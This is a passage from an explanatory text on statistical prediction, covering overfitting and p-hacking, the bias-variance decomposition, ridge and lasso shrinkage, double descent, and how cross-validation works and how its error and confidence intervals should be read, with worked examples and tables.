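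That last figure is the squared correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, which doesn't penalize predictions for being too spread out. If R² is instead defined as one minus the mean squared error divided by the outcome's variance, it is about −0.6 for new people when the predictors are normally distributed, so predicting the average for everybody would be more accurate. Adjusted R², the correction that most statistical software prints, is about 0.07. It estimates how well the best equation would predict, and the fitted equation can't do that well.

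With 200 people and five predictors whose correlations are all 0.4, the three figures are 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30. So this kind of overfitting is a minor problem for a researcher with a few strong predictors and a reasonable sample, as long as they chose the analysis in advance.

### Overfitting by the analyst

The formulas account for the parameters in the final equation, but not for what the analyst tried before arriving at it. Suppose somebody has 20 candidate variables, all unrelated to the outcome and to one another, and keeps the one that fits best. If the noise has variance 1, a variable chosen in advance would reduce the sum of squared errors by 1 on average. The best of 20 reduces it by almost 5, and the gap between training error and error on new outcomes grows in the same proportion. Cp still includes a penalty for only one parameter, so it would be lower for the equation with the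 useless variable than for the one without it about 97% of the time.

Psychologists use the term p-hacking for choosing an analysis partly by whether it gives a significant or otherwise attractive result. Yarkoni and Westfall describe it as procedural overfitting, because the researcher fits the analysis to chance patterns in the sample just as an estimation procedure fits parameters to them. The choices may look innocent, such as which of two outcome measures to report or whether to adjust for a covariate. Yarkoni and Westfall cite simulations by Simmons and colleagues in which moderate flexibility in such choices produced false positives more than 60% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. In a survey of academic psychologists by John and colleagues, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking the results, and 38% admitted deciding whether to exclude data after seeing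 how it would change the results.

P-hacking resembles overfitting but is harder to correct. Anyone can count the coefficients in a published regression, but few researchers record every analysis they considered, and some choices would have come up only if the data had looked different. Preregistration removes these choices by having researchers publish their plan before collecting data.

### The bias-variance decomposition

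Fewer parameters mean less absorbed noise, but a model with too few of them will miss real patterns. The bias-variance decomposition puts both problems on the same scale. Take a patient with inputs x, whose outcome is y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let f̂(x) be the prediction from a model fitted to one training set, and f̄(x) the average of such predictions over all the training sets that might have been drawn. The error is then a sum of three parts:

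y − f̂(x) = ε + [f(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f̂(x)].

Squaring this and averaging over training sets and new outcomes gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because the new patient's noise is independent of the training data and because f̂(x) is, on average, equal to f̄(x). What remains is

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − f̄(x)]² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²].

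Only better inputs can reduce the first term. The second term is the squared bias, the error from the model being wrong on average. The third is the variance, the error from the model changing with the training sample. Averaged over patients, the sum of the three terms is the procedure's average test error.

Yarkoni and Westfall give the extreme case of a psychologist who predicts an extraversion score of 15 for every person. The prediction never changes with the data, so it has no variance, and all of its error apart from the noise is bias. Least squares with the correct equation has no bias, but in the example with 50 observations and 20 parameters its variance is 0.69.

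### A false model that predicts better

The decomposition explains how a regression without a genuine cause can outpredict the correct equation, as Shmueli showed. Suppose the truth is

y = b₁x₁ + 0.1x₂ + noise,

where the noise has variance 1 and the inputs are independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One analyst fits both coefficients and another leaves out x₂. Neither includes an intercept.

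The second analyst's predictions are off by 0.1x₂ on average, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01. For this analyst, x₂ acts as extra noise, which in effect raises the noise variance to 1.01, and the variance from estimating one coefficient is 1.01/(n − 2). The first analyst has no bias, but the variance from estimating two coefficients is 2/(n − 3).

| Observations | Model | Squared bias | Variance | Expected test error |
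|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | without x₂ | 0.010 | 0.021 | 1.031 |
| 50 | true form | 0 | 0.043 | 1.043 |
| 500 | without x₂ | 0.010 | 0.002 | 1.012 |
| 500 | true form | 0 | 0.004 | 1.004 |

The false model predicts better than the true model with 50 observations, equally well with 103, and worse with 500. With fewer than 103, an analyst who chose the model that predicts better and concluded that x₂ has no effect would be wrong.

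Shmueli reports a general condition from Wu, Harris and McAuley. Leaving out q inputs from a correct linear regression lowers the expected error when qσ² is greater than the sum of squares, over the observations, of the part of those inputs' combined contribution that the remaining inputs cannot reproduce. Here qσ² is 1 and the sum is about 0.01 × n, so the condition holds with 50 observations, where the sum is about 0.5, but not with 500, where it is about 5. The condition is easier to satisfy when the data are very noisy, the sample is small, or the omitted inputs have small coefficients or vary little. High correlation among the inputs also helps, because the remaining inputs can then stand in for the omitted ones.

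### Penalties

An analyst does not have to choose between keeping x₂ and dropping it. Suppose the estimate of a coefficient b is right on average and has variance v, and the analyst multiplies it by a number c between 0 and 1. This adds bias and removes variance, so the expected squared mistake becomes

(1 − c)²b² + c²v,

which is smallest when c = b²/(b² + v). This is always below 1 for an estimate with any variance, so some shrinkage would always help if we knew the right amount. For x₂ with 50 observations, b² is 0.01 and v is about 0.021, so the best c is about 0.32. The expected squared mistake is then 0.007, compared with 0.010 for dropping the variable and 0.021 for leaving the estimate alone.

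Nobody knows b beforehand, so practical methods shrink all the coefficients by a common rule. Ridge regression minimises the training error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The lasso uses the sum of their absolute values instead. If the inputs are uncorrelated in the sample and have variance 1, ridge divides every least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ, while the lasso moves each one towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if its absolute value was less than λ/2. The hyperparameter λ controls how much bias the analyst accepts, and analysts usually choose it by cross-validation.

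Yarkoni and Westfall simulated two situations. With 100 observations and 50 inputs that each contributed a little, least squares overfitted badly, and the lasso did better on new data at a wide range of penalties. With 1,000 observations and 20 inputs, of which five mattered, the lasso had at most a small advantage at carefully chosen penalties, and a heavy penalty made its predictions much worse. The diabetes data resemble the second case, and Nakatani and Hashimoto's lasso predicted barely better than ordinary logistic regression.

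Statisticians also use shrinkage outside machine learning. When they fit multilevel models to pupils in many schools, for example, they pull each school's estimate towards the overall average, which biases the individual estimates but makes them more accurate as a group. Del Giudice points out in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (2024) that the lasso assumes most effects are zero. This assumption often improves prediction even when it is false, so a lasso that predicts well and keeps few variables is weak evidence that few variables matter.

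### Beyond the interpolation threshold

According to the classical account, bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more flexible, so test error first falls and then rises in a U-shaped curve. Test error should be highest when the model is flexible enough to pass through every training point, which statisticians call interpolation. Trevor Hastie and two co-authors warn in a well-known textbook that a model with zero training error will typically predict poorly.

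Large neural networks often have zero training error and still predict well. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted the labels perfectly. The same kind of network, trained on the correct labels, classified new photographs accurately, even though it was flexible enough to fit pure noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues plotted test error against model size for several methods, including random forests and small neural networks. As size increased, the error followed the usual U-shaped curve up to the interpolation threshold, where the model could just fit every training point, and then fell again. They named this pattern double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues found it in deep networks the following year.

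Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the theory for linear regression. With more parameters than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, so the result depends on how the procedure chooses among them. They studied the set with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution. It is what ridge regression approaches as λ shrinks to zero, and also where gradient descent ends up if it starts with every coefficient at zero. (Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts the parameters repeatedly in whichever direction reduces the training error fastest.)

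Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, that the true coefficients have a sum of squares r², and that n and p are both large, with a ratio γ = p/n. The expected test error exceeds the noise variance σ² by

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The first expression is all variance and is the large-sample version of p/(n − p − 1). In the second, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. For σ² = 1 and r² = 5, they give:

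| Parameters per observation | Squared bias | Variance | Total above noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Near the threshold, there is little or no choice of coefficients that fit the data, and fitting every noisy point may require very large positive and negative ones. With more inputs, the procedure can spread the same fit over many small coefficients, so the predictions change less from sample to sample. The bias rises because n observations provide less information about the p coefficients as p grows. Predicting zero for everyone would score 5.

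The second descent in this example still leads to a poor model. The best interpolating model's error exceeds the noise by 3.47, while that of a regression with half as many parameters as observations exceeds it by only 1. Hastie and colleagues found that large models did better when the inputs were less artificial. If the small models leave out part of the true relationship, adding inputs reduces bias, and the lowest error can lie beyond the threshold. If a few hidden variables drive both the outcome and a great many inputs, each new input is another noisy measurement of those variables, and the error can keep falling as inputs are added.

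### Why interpolation is sometimes harmless

The linear theory suggests that how good an interpolating model is depends on which solution the procedure selects among those that fit the data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate this by fitting polynomials to noisy points. They use Legendre polynomials, a standard family in which, with the usual scaling, higher-degree members need larger coefficients to have the same influence on the curve. The minimum-norm solution avoids large coefficients, so it fits as much of the data as possible with low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones mainly to reach the remaining points. The result is a smooth curve with small, sharp deviations at the training points. Changing the scaling, and so the strength of the preference for low degrees, did not affect the error below the threshold, where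 only one solution was available. It did affect the error above the threshold, though a wide range of settings worked well.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is special to neural networks or even new, and traces double descent to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Wilson recommends a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions, instead of a hard limit on what the model can represent. In one demonstration, Wilson fitted three polynomials to data from three functions of varying complexity: one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two at every sample size. Wilson also considers "trade-off" a misnomer, because such a model can have both low bias and low variance.

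Wilson supports the argument with a theorem that is decades old. Before seeing the data, give every possible model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the following then holds for all the models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

The bound depends on the weight of the model the procedure selects, not on how many others it could have chosen. One way to assign weights is by file size, giving a model that compresses to C bits a weight of about 2⁻ᶜ. For a network trained on 50,000 images that compresses to 5,000 bits, the square root is about 0.19 when δ is 0.05. If the network compressed only to 32 million bits, the bound would be far above 1, too high to be useful. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues, who used this kind of theorem to prove, with 95% confidence,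 that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on a standard set of photographs in ten classes.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) find explanations that appeal to simplicity unsatisfactory. In classical learning theory, a class of models is simple if it cannot fit arbitrary data, and a theorem shows that training error is then close to test error for every model in the class. The newer explanations instead call individual models simple, for example because they have small coefficients or short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects these properties to good prediction, so calling such models simple makes a substantive assumption look like an established principle.

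Wilson's theorem answers part of this objection, since it provides a guarantee for an individual network that compresses well. But it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour complicated models, so it gives no reason to prefer simplicity. This preference helps because many real data sets happen to have patterns that a compressible model can fit, which the theorem doesn't explain. In the polynomial example, a preference for low degrees would be a handicap if the true curve oscillated rapidly.

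### What changes for the classical account

Double descent contradicts the rule that variance keeps rising with the number of parameters. It does not affect the bias-variance decomposition, which is an identity that holds for any procedure judged by squared error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about the decomposition and adds that double descent does not imply that larger models always predict better.

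Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, gives another reason why statisticians did not expect a second descent. Much of the classical theory concerns new outcomes at the training inputs, where a second descent cannot occur. An interpolating model predicts each training outcome exactly, including its noise, so its expected error on a new outcome at the same input is σ² from the old noise plus σ² from the new. This total of 2σ² matches the earlier factor of 1 + p/n when p = n, and it stays the same however many more parameters the analyst adds. Interpolation can be harmless only at new inputs, where the model can be smoother than it is at the training points.

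New inputs also complicate the classical account for small models. Curth simulated 100 observations with five inputs and predicted each outcome by averaging the outcomes of the k nearest training cases. At the training inputs, a single neighbour gives no bias. At new inputs, the nearest case may be some distance away, and averaging several cases on different sides of the new one can reduce bias. Between one and ten neighbours, a larger k reduced both bias and variance, so there was no trade-off between them.

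In earlier work, Curth and two colleagues replotted some of Belkin's examples, including the trees and linear regressions, against the effective number of parameters. The effective number measures how strongly predictions depend on individual training outcomes, and for ordinary least squares it equals p. Beyond the threshold, adding raw parameters reduced the effective number used for new cases, so the error traced a single U-shaped curve when plotted against the effective number. On this reading, the classical advice about complexity was sound for these methods, but the raw parameter count was a bad measure of complexity.

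A large gap between training and test error therefore doesn't prove overfitting, if overfitting means that the test error is higher than it needs to be. In the claims data from the first section, the random forest had a much larger gap than logistic regression but still did slightly better on new patients. Curth prefers the term "benign interpolation" to the more common "benign overfitting" because "overfitting" already implies harm.

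Curth warns that interpolation remains risky where inputs recur. If a hospital records age only in broad bands and most other inputs as yes or no, many future patients will have exactly the same recorded inputs as somebody in the training data, and a model that reproduces that person's outcome will reproduce the noise too. In the linear theory, interpolating is seldom the best choice even for new inputs. Hastie and colleagues found that when the inputs are uncorrelated, ridge regression with the best penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of parameters to observations. They found an exception when the signal lies mainly along the directions in which the inputs vary most, as with the hidden variables. The best penalty can then shrink to zero. They also proved that, in large samples, choosing the ridge penalty by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the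 rest does as well as knowing the best penalty in advance.

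## Running cross-validation and reading its result

Cross-validation lets analysts estimate test error without permanently setting aside part of the data. One application is choosing a ridge penalty by leaving out one observation at a time. With 50 patients, holding out ten leaves 40 for fitting and only ten losses to average. Cross-validation uses every patient for both fitting and testing, but never tests a model on a patient used to fit it.

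### The procedure

With K folds, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Assign the n observations at random to K folds of about equal size.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model to the other K − 1 folds.
3. Predict the outcomes in the first fold with that model, and record each loss.
4. Do the same for every other fold. Each observation then has one loss, from a model whose training data did not include it.
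5. Average the n losses. This average is the cross-validation error.
6. Fit the model to all n observations for actual use.

The K models from steps 2 to 4 serve only to estimate the error, so the analyst can discard them afterwards. Random folds suit independent observations. If the data include several records per patient, each patient's records have to stay in one fold, and data ordered in time need a different arrangement. When K = n, each fold contains one observation, and the method is usually called leave-one-out.

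### Origins in psychology and statistics

Cross-validation came from statistics and psychology, though many people think computer scientists invented it, according to the notebook page *cross validation*. In 1931 Larson, who was studying regression in education, split a sample at random, fitted an equation to one part and tested it on the other to see how far the correlation between predictions and outcomes would fall. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, called Larson's inferences from the result statistically reckless and said they led Wherry to devise adjusted R². A single split wastes data because half the sample is never used to fit the equation. According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019), Mosier solved this at a 1950 symposium by fitting an equation to each half and testing it on the other,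 which is cross-validation with K = 2.

Mosteller and Tukey gave a clear general account of leave-one-out in 1968, writing that it "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone extended the method by using the cross-validation error to choose a predictor as well as to assess one. He reported that Geisser had arrived at the same idea independently, and *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) also credits Allen, who published in 1974. Geisser had a larger aim, arguing in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (Geisser, 1975) that statisticians had wrongly emphasized parameters when they should be making statements about things people can observe. Stone was more cautious and preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", "which has a ring of excessive confidence about it".

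### Leave-one-out by hand

Suppose we have five observations with x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and y = 1, 2, 4, 5, 8. The simplest model ignores x and predicts the mean, 4, for every observation. The errors are −3, −2, 0, 1 and 4, so the training error, which is their average square, is 30/5 = 6. For leave-one-out, we predict each outcome from the mean of the other four. The last observation, for example, gets a prediction of (1 + 2 + 4 + 5)/4 = 3 and an error of 5 instead of 4. The five errors are −3.75, −2.5, 0, 1.25 and 5, and their average square is 9.375.

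A least-squares line fitted to all five points is y = −1.1 + 1.7x. Its training error is 0.22. Leaving out the last point changes the line to y = −0.5 + 1.4x, which predicts 6.5 at x = 5, so the error there is 1.5 instead of 0.6. The full results are:

| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Prediction when left out | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
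| 2 | 2 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 2.43 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 6 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.50 |

The average squared error in the last column is 0.89, four times the training error but still far below the 9.375 for the mean.

Nobody has to fit five lines to get these numbers. An observation's leverage, h, is the amount by which its own fitted value rises when its outcome rises by 1. For a straight line it is 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)², so the end points have the highest leverage. For any least-squares regression,

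error when left out = residual / (1 − h).

At x = 5 this is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. To see why it works, suppose we replace the outcome 8 with 6.5, the value predicted by the line through the other four points. The new point lies on that line, so a fit to all five points gives the same line, with a fitted value of 6.5. If we then raise the outcome by 1.5, back to 8, the fitted value rises by h × 1.5 = 0.9, to 7.4, which leaves a residual of (1 − h) × 1.5 = 0.6. The same reasoning applies to the mean, where every leverage is 1/5 and every error grows by a factor of 5/4.

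Software packages may average errors differently. Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025), in *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments*, compute the root mean squared error in each fold and average the K results. With one observation per fold, this gives the mean absolute error, here 0.79. Averaging the squared errors and then taking the square root gives √0.89, or 0.94.

Stone applied leave-one-out cross-validation to a pilot-plant experiment with five factors, each at two settings, and one run for each of the 32 combinations. In this balanced design every leverage is p/n, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of runs, so the leave-one-out error is the training error divided by (1 − p/n)². The leave-one-out error was 9.2 for a model with only the mean. Adding the five main effects lowered it to 5.9, adding the two-way interactions raised it to 8.8, and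 adding the three-way interactions raised it to 14.4. The standard estimate of the noise variance, which divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p, fell at every step, from 8.9 to 2.7.

In 1992 Breiman objected to using cross-validation on designed experiments. As Weese and colleagues summarise his argument, cross-validation treats the inputs as random draws from a population, but an experimenter chooses them and may only want predictions at the same settings. If the equation is right and the noise variance is σ², the expected leave-one-out error for Stone's model with 16 parameters is σ²/(1 − 16/32) = 2σ², while the expected error on new outcomes at the old settings is 1.5σ². Weese and colleagues tested cross-validation on simulated experiments and found leave-one-out often useful for small designs and K-fold less consistent. They had expected leave-one-out to do better because removing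 one run at a time preserves more of the design's structure.

### Training size and computing cost

The models in cross-validation have less training data than the final model, so on average they predict slightly worse and the cross-validation error is somewhat too high. Stone noted that leave-one-out is strictly relevant to samples of n − 1. For linear regression, the earlier formula for the expected test error, 1 + p/(n − p − 1), gives the size of this bias. With 20 parameters, the expected cross-validation errors are:

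| Folds | Share of data in each fit | 50 observations | 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6.00 | 1.087 |
| 5 | 80% | 2.05 | 1.053 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.83 | 1.047 |
| n (leave-one-out) | all but one | 1.71 | 1.042 |
| *Final model* | *100%* | *1.69* | *1.042* |

The number of folds hardly matters with 500 observations, but with 50, using two folds would make a mediocre model look terrible, because each fit would have only 25 observations, barely enough to estimate 20 parameters.

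More folds also require more computing. Leave-one-out takes almost no extra computing for least squares because of the shortcut, but for most other methods it requires n separate fits. On Nakatani and Hashimoto's training data, it would mean growing 46,648 random forests. Five or ten folds are a reasonable compromise when each fit is slow and the sample is not tiny.

### The variance of leave-one-out

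Textbooks often warn that leave-one-out, although nearly unbiased, has high variance. The usual argument is that its training sets are almost identical, so its errors are highly correlated, and an average of correlated numbers varies more than an average of independent ones. Baygin and colleagues repeat a version of this warning in their 2026 tutorial. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) wrote that the low bias of cross-validation is "often paid for by high variability".

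O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show that the argument from overlap is wrong in general. They start from the fact that each observation affects the cross-validation error in two ways, through its own loss when it is held out and through the models it helps to fit. Let vᵢ be observation i's share of all the held-out losses, and wᵢ its share of all the training. The main part of the variance is then

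σ_V² Σvᵢ² + σ_T² Σwᵢ² + 2γ Σvᵢwᵢ.

Here σ_V² measures how much the expected loss differs from one held-out observation to another, σ_T² measures how much a single training observation shifts the expected performance of the model, and γ is the covariance between the two effects. In K-fold cross-validation, every observation contributes one loss and helps to fit K − 1 models, so both of its shares are exactly 1/n. The variance is therefore

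(σ_V² + σ_T² + 2γ)/n,

and K does not appear. Using more folds makes the training sets overlap more, but no observation's share of the training changes.

This is a first-order result, so it leaves out terms that shrink faster than 1/n as the sample grows. It requires independent observations from one population, folds chosen without regard to the data, and a fitting procedure that ignores the order of the observations. The joint effects of two or more observations, beyond the sum of their separate effects, must contribute less than order 1/n to the variance. The effects of single observations must also converge to the same limits whatever share of the data is used for training. O'Connell and Speiser give the example of a ridge penalty set in proportion to the full sample size and then applied to smaller training sets. The penalty is heavier relative to the size of the training set when K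 is small, so the variance can depend on K.

The same formula shows why K-fold is better than repeated random splitting, in which the analyst holds out a fresh random portion of the data each time. With ten random splits that each hold out 10%, about 35% of observations are never in a test set, while others are in several. These unequal shares add

(1/nS) × [(p/q)σ_V² + (q/p)σ_T² − 2γ]

to the variance, where S is the number of splits and p and q are now the shares of the data for training and testing. If σ_T² and γ are negligible, ten splits of 90% and 10% have a variance 90% higher than ten-fold cross-validation, for the same number of fits. With 100 splits the penalty falls to 9%.

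The number of folds does matter at second order. Different random assignments to folds give slightly different errors, and O'Connell and Speiser call the resulting variance split noise. Repeating K-fold cross-validation with new folds and averaging the results reduces it. Leave-one-out has no split noise, because there is only one way to leave out each observation once, so it has the lowest variance of any number of folds if the remaining variance does not rise with the training size. O'Connell and Speiser expect this condition to hold for well-behaved methods but also give counterexamples. They simulated a method that predicts from weighted averages of nearby outcomes, using samples of 250 to 1,000. At 250, the variance for both squared error and the Brier score fell steadily from two folds through five and ten to leave-one-out.

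AUC is an exception because it compares patients who returned with patients who did not. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation makes this comparison only within each fold, so it uses about 1/K of the possible pairs. The noise from which pairs are compared grows with K, and in the simulations five folds had a lower variance than ten. Leave-one-out cannot compute an AUC within folds, since a fold of one patient contains no pairs.

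The variance may still be high for unstable methods. The theory assumes that joint effects are small, but they can be large when a prediction depends on a few training observations or when a small change in the data changes which variables are chosen. Efron and Tibshirani's complaint also still applies, because they were comparing cross-validation with bootstrap estimates, which resample the data with replacement. Some of those estimates combine training errors with held-out errors, and O'Connell and Speiser's comparison of designs does not cover such combinations.

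### Which test error cross-validation estimates

A hospital that fits a model to all its data wants to know that model's test error. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for least squares the cross-validation error is a better estimate of the procedure's average test error across training sets than of the test error of the hospital's own model. They assume that the outcomes are a linear function of the inputs plus independent normal noise with constant variance.

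They first observe that adding a linear function of the inputs to the outcomes leaves the cross-validation error unchanged. If we add 3x to each outcome in the five-point example, the slope of every fitted line increases by 3, the predictions rise by as much as the outcomes, and the cross-validation error is still 0.89. Subtracting the fitted line −1.1 + 1.7x from the outcomes leaves the residuals, and cross-validating those gives the same error. So, for given inputs, the cross-validation error depends on the outcomes only through the residuals.

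The fitted line's test error, by contrast, depends on the outcomes only through the estimated coefficients, which determine how far the line is from the true one. In least squares with normal noise, the coefficients and the residuals are independent given the inputs, so the cross-validation error is also independent of the fitted line's test error.

This means that if two hospitals had patients with identical inputs, but outcomes drawn separately from the same population, the first hospital could estimate its model's test error just as well from the second hospital's cross-validation error as from its own.

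This matters more when test errors vary widely between models. With 100 observations, 20 independent standard normal inputs and a noise variance of 1, the test errors of fitted models average about 1.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A hospital whose model has an unluckily high test error of 1.35 cannot discover this by cross-validation. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the sample grows, the differences between models soon become small compared with the uncertainty of the cross-validation error. Bates and colleagues show that these differences remain important when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the sample.

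Holding out data avoids the problem if the analyst then uses the model that was tested. But if Nakatani and Hashimoto had refitted their logistic regression to all 69,973 patients, the hold-out error, like a cross-validation error, would mainly have estimated the procedure's average error.

The proof covers only least squares with the right equation. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validation error and the fitted model's test error, and in an experiment with penalised regression the two were weakly related. For these methods, treating the cross-validation result as the average error over training sets is only approximately right, but it is more accurate than treating it as the error of the fitted model.

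### Why the usual confidence interval is too narrow

Analysts often attach a confidence interval to a cross-validation error by treating the n losses as independent. They divide the standard deviation of the losses by √n and multiply by 1.645 for a 90% interval or 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The losses are not independent. Two observations in the same fold get their predictions from the same model, so an unlucky fit raises both losses. Observations in different folds get their predictions from different models, but with ten folds, any two of these models share eight-ninths of their training data. Each observation also helped to fit the model that predicted the other. If a fold contains m observations, the variance of the average loss is

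a/n + b(m − 1)/n + c(n − m)/n,

where a is the variance of a single loss, b the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and c the covariance of two losses in different folds. The usual interval includes only a/n. Both covariances are typically positive, so the interval is too narrow.

Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which affected a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty and used ten-fold cross-validation. The 90% intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of 10%. The true variance was about 2.65 times the usual estimate, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 (√2.65) times as wide. Even a weak correlation, averaging less than 0.02 between pairs of losses, is enough to inflate the variance this much, because each loss has 89 others to be correlated with.

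Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance based on a single run of cross-validation is unbiased under every distribution of the data, so we can't correct the interval by plugging in unbiased estimates of b and c from the losses. The problem appears when we try to build an estimator from squares and products of the losses. If μ is the expected loss, the square of a loss has expectation a + μ², and the product of two losses has expectation b + μ² or c + μ². The weights on a, b and c in the variance formula add up to 1, so an estimator with those weights has an expectation equal to the variance plus μ². Removing μ² would require weights that add up to 0, which would no longer give the variance. From a single run, we can't tell whether the losses are high because shared training data pushed them up together or because the expected loss is higher.

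The missing covariance does not always matter. O'Connell and Speiser show that it disappears at first order when a model minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, such as log loss for a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood. It can matter a good deal for other scores, and in their simulation with the Brier score it made up 45% of the first-order variance, which would make the usual interval about a quarter too narrow. In large samples the usual interval is valid for a different quantity, the average test error of the K models fitted in that run, but few people want to know it.

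Some researchers repeat cross-validation 100 times with different folds and report the standard deviation of the results as if it were a standard error. That figure measures only the variation caused by the choice of folds, because repetition adds no new patients, as Baygin and colleagues point out. For repeated random splits, Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. It multiplies the variance of the results by 1/S + q/p instead of 1/S, where S is the number of splits, q is the share of the data held out and p is the share used for training. For ten splits that hold out 10%, the multiplier rises from 0.10 to 0.21. O'Connell and Speiser found that this correction is exact at first order only under a particular condition, which holds in the limit when the model minimises the reported loss. Otherwise the correction can be too large or too small.

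### Nested resampling and small samples

Bates and colleagues get around the impossibility result by using more than one run. They set aside one fold and cross-validate within the remaining folds, which gives an estimate A of the test error. They then fit the model to all the remaining folds and average its losses on the fold they had set aside, which gives a second estimate B. Since the observations behind B played no part in A or in the fit, the errors in A and B are uncorrelated, and

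E[(A − T)²] = E[(A − B)²] − E[(B − T)²],

where T is the test error of the model fitted to the remaining folds. The analyst can calculate both parts of the right-hand side. The first is the average squared difference between A and B. The second is the variance of the losses in the fold set aside, divided by the number of losses, because those losses are independent once the model is fixed. Averaging over every fold and 200 random partitions gives a stable figure for the typical squared error of cross-validation, and so the width of the interval.

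Bates and colleagues call this method nested cross-validation, a name more often used for a way of tuning hyperparameters. It needs about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. The simulation with 90 observations took about ten seconds on a personal computer, but a large neural network would require too much computation. The intervals are for the test error of the fitted model, because Bates and colleagues did not know how to construct them for the average test error of the fitting procedure.

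They also tried the method on real data by drawing small samples from two large data sets and using the remaining observations to find the true test error. One data set records crime rates in American communities, and the other records radar measurements of corn and oat fields. The table gives the percentage of nominal 90% intervals that missed the test error of the model fitted to the whole small sample. The last column is for a single split, with 80% of the sample for training and 20% for testing, followed by a refit to the whole sample.

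| Data | Observations | Usual interval | Nested resampling | Single split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 50 | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Crime rates | 100 | 17% | 9% | 25% |
| Crops | 50 | 14% | 8% | 35% |
| Crops | 100 | 12% | 9% | 19% |

The intervals from nested resampling missed at close to the nominal 10% rate except with 50 communities, where they missed too often despite being on average 2.8 times as wide as the usual ones. The single split did worst throughout, partly because holding out 20% of 50 communities leaves only ten for testing.

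The usual intervals improve as the sample grows relative to the number of inputs. For least squares with 20 inputs, Bates and colleagues found that the intervals missed about 15% of the time with 200 observations, and that coverage remained poor until there were about 400.

Small samples would give imprecise results even if the losses were independent. Baygin and colleagues warn of wide error bars at the sample sizes common in brain imaging. If a classifier correctly classifies 75% of 30 people, the ordinary 95% interval for its accuracy is 75% plus or minus 15.5 percentage points. With 100 people, it is plus or minus 8.5. Widening the 100-person interval by the factor of 1.6 from the simulation would make it plus or minus 13.6, so a study of that size could not reliably distinguish an accuracy of 65% from one of 85%.

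## Choosing and comparing models without using up the test data

The usual confidence interval for a model's accuracy is valid only if the analyst would have reported that model whatever it scored. In practice, analysts try several models and report the best, so part of the reported score is luck.

### The best of 100 equal models

Suppose that 100 models each have a true accuracy of 70%, and that their errors on a test set of 200 cases are independent. The standard error of one model's score is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 78%. The usual 95% interval around that score runs from 72% to 84%, which excludes the 70% accuracy the model would have on new cases.

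The bias grows slowly with the number of models, from 5 points for the best of ten to 10.5 for the best of 1,000. More test cases reduce it, and with 20,000 of them the score of the best of 100 models would be only 0.8 points too high. Real models also share many errors, because some cases are hard for all of them. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the shared variation moves all the scores together and can't put one model ahead of the others by chance, so the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For the best of 100 models on 200 cases, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the bias from 8 points to 2.6.

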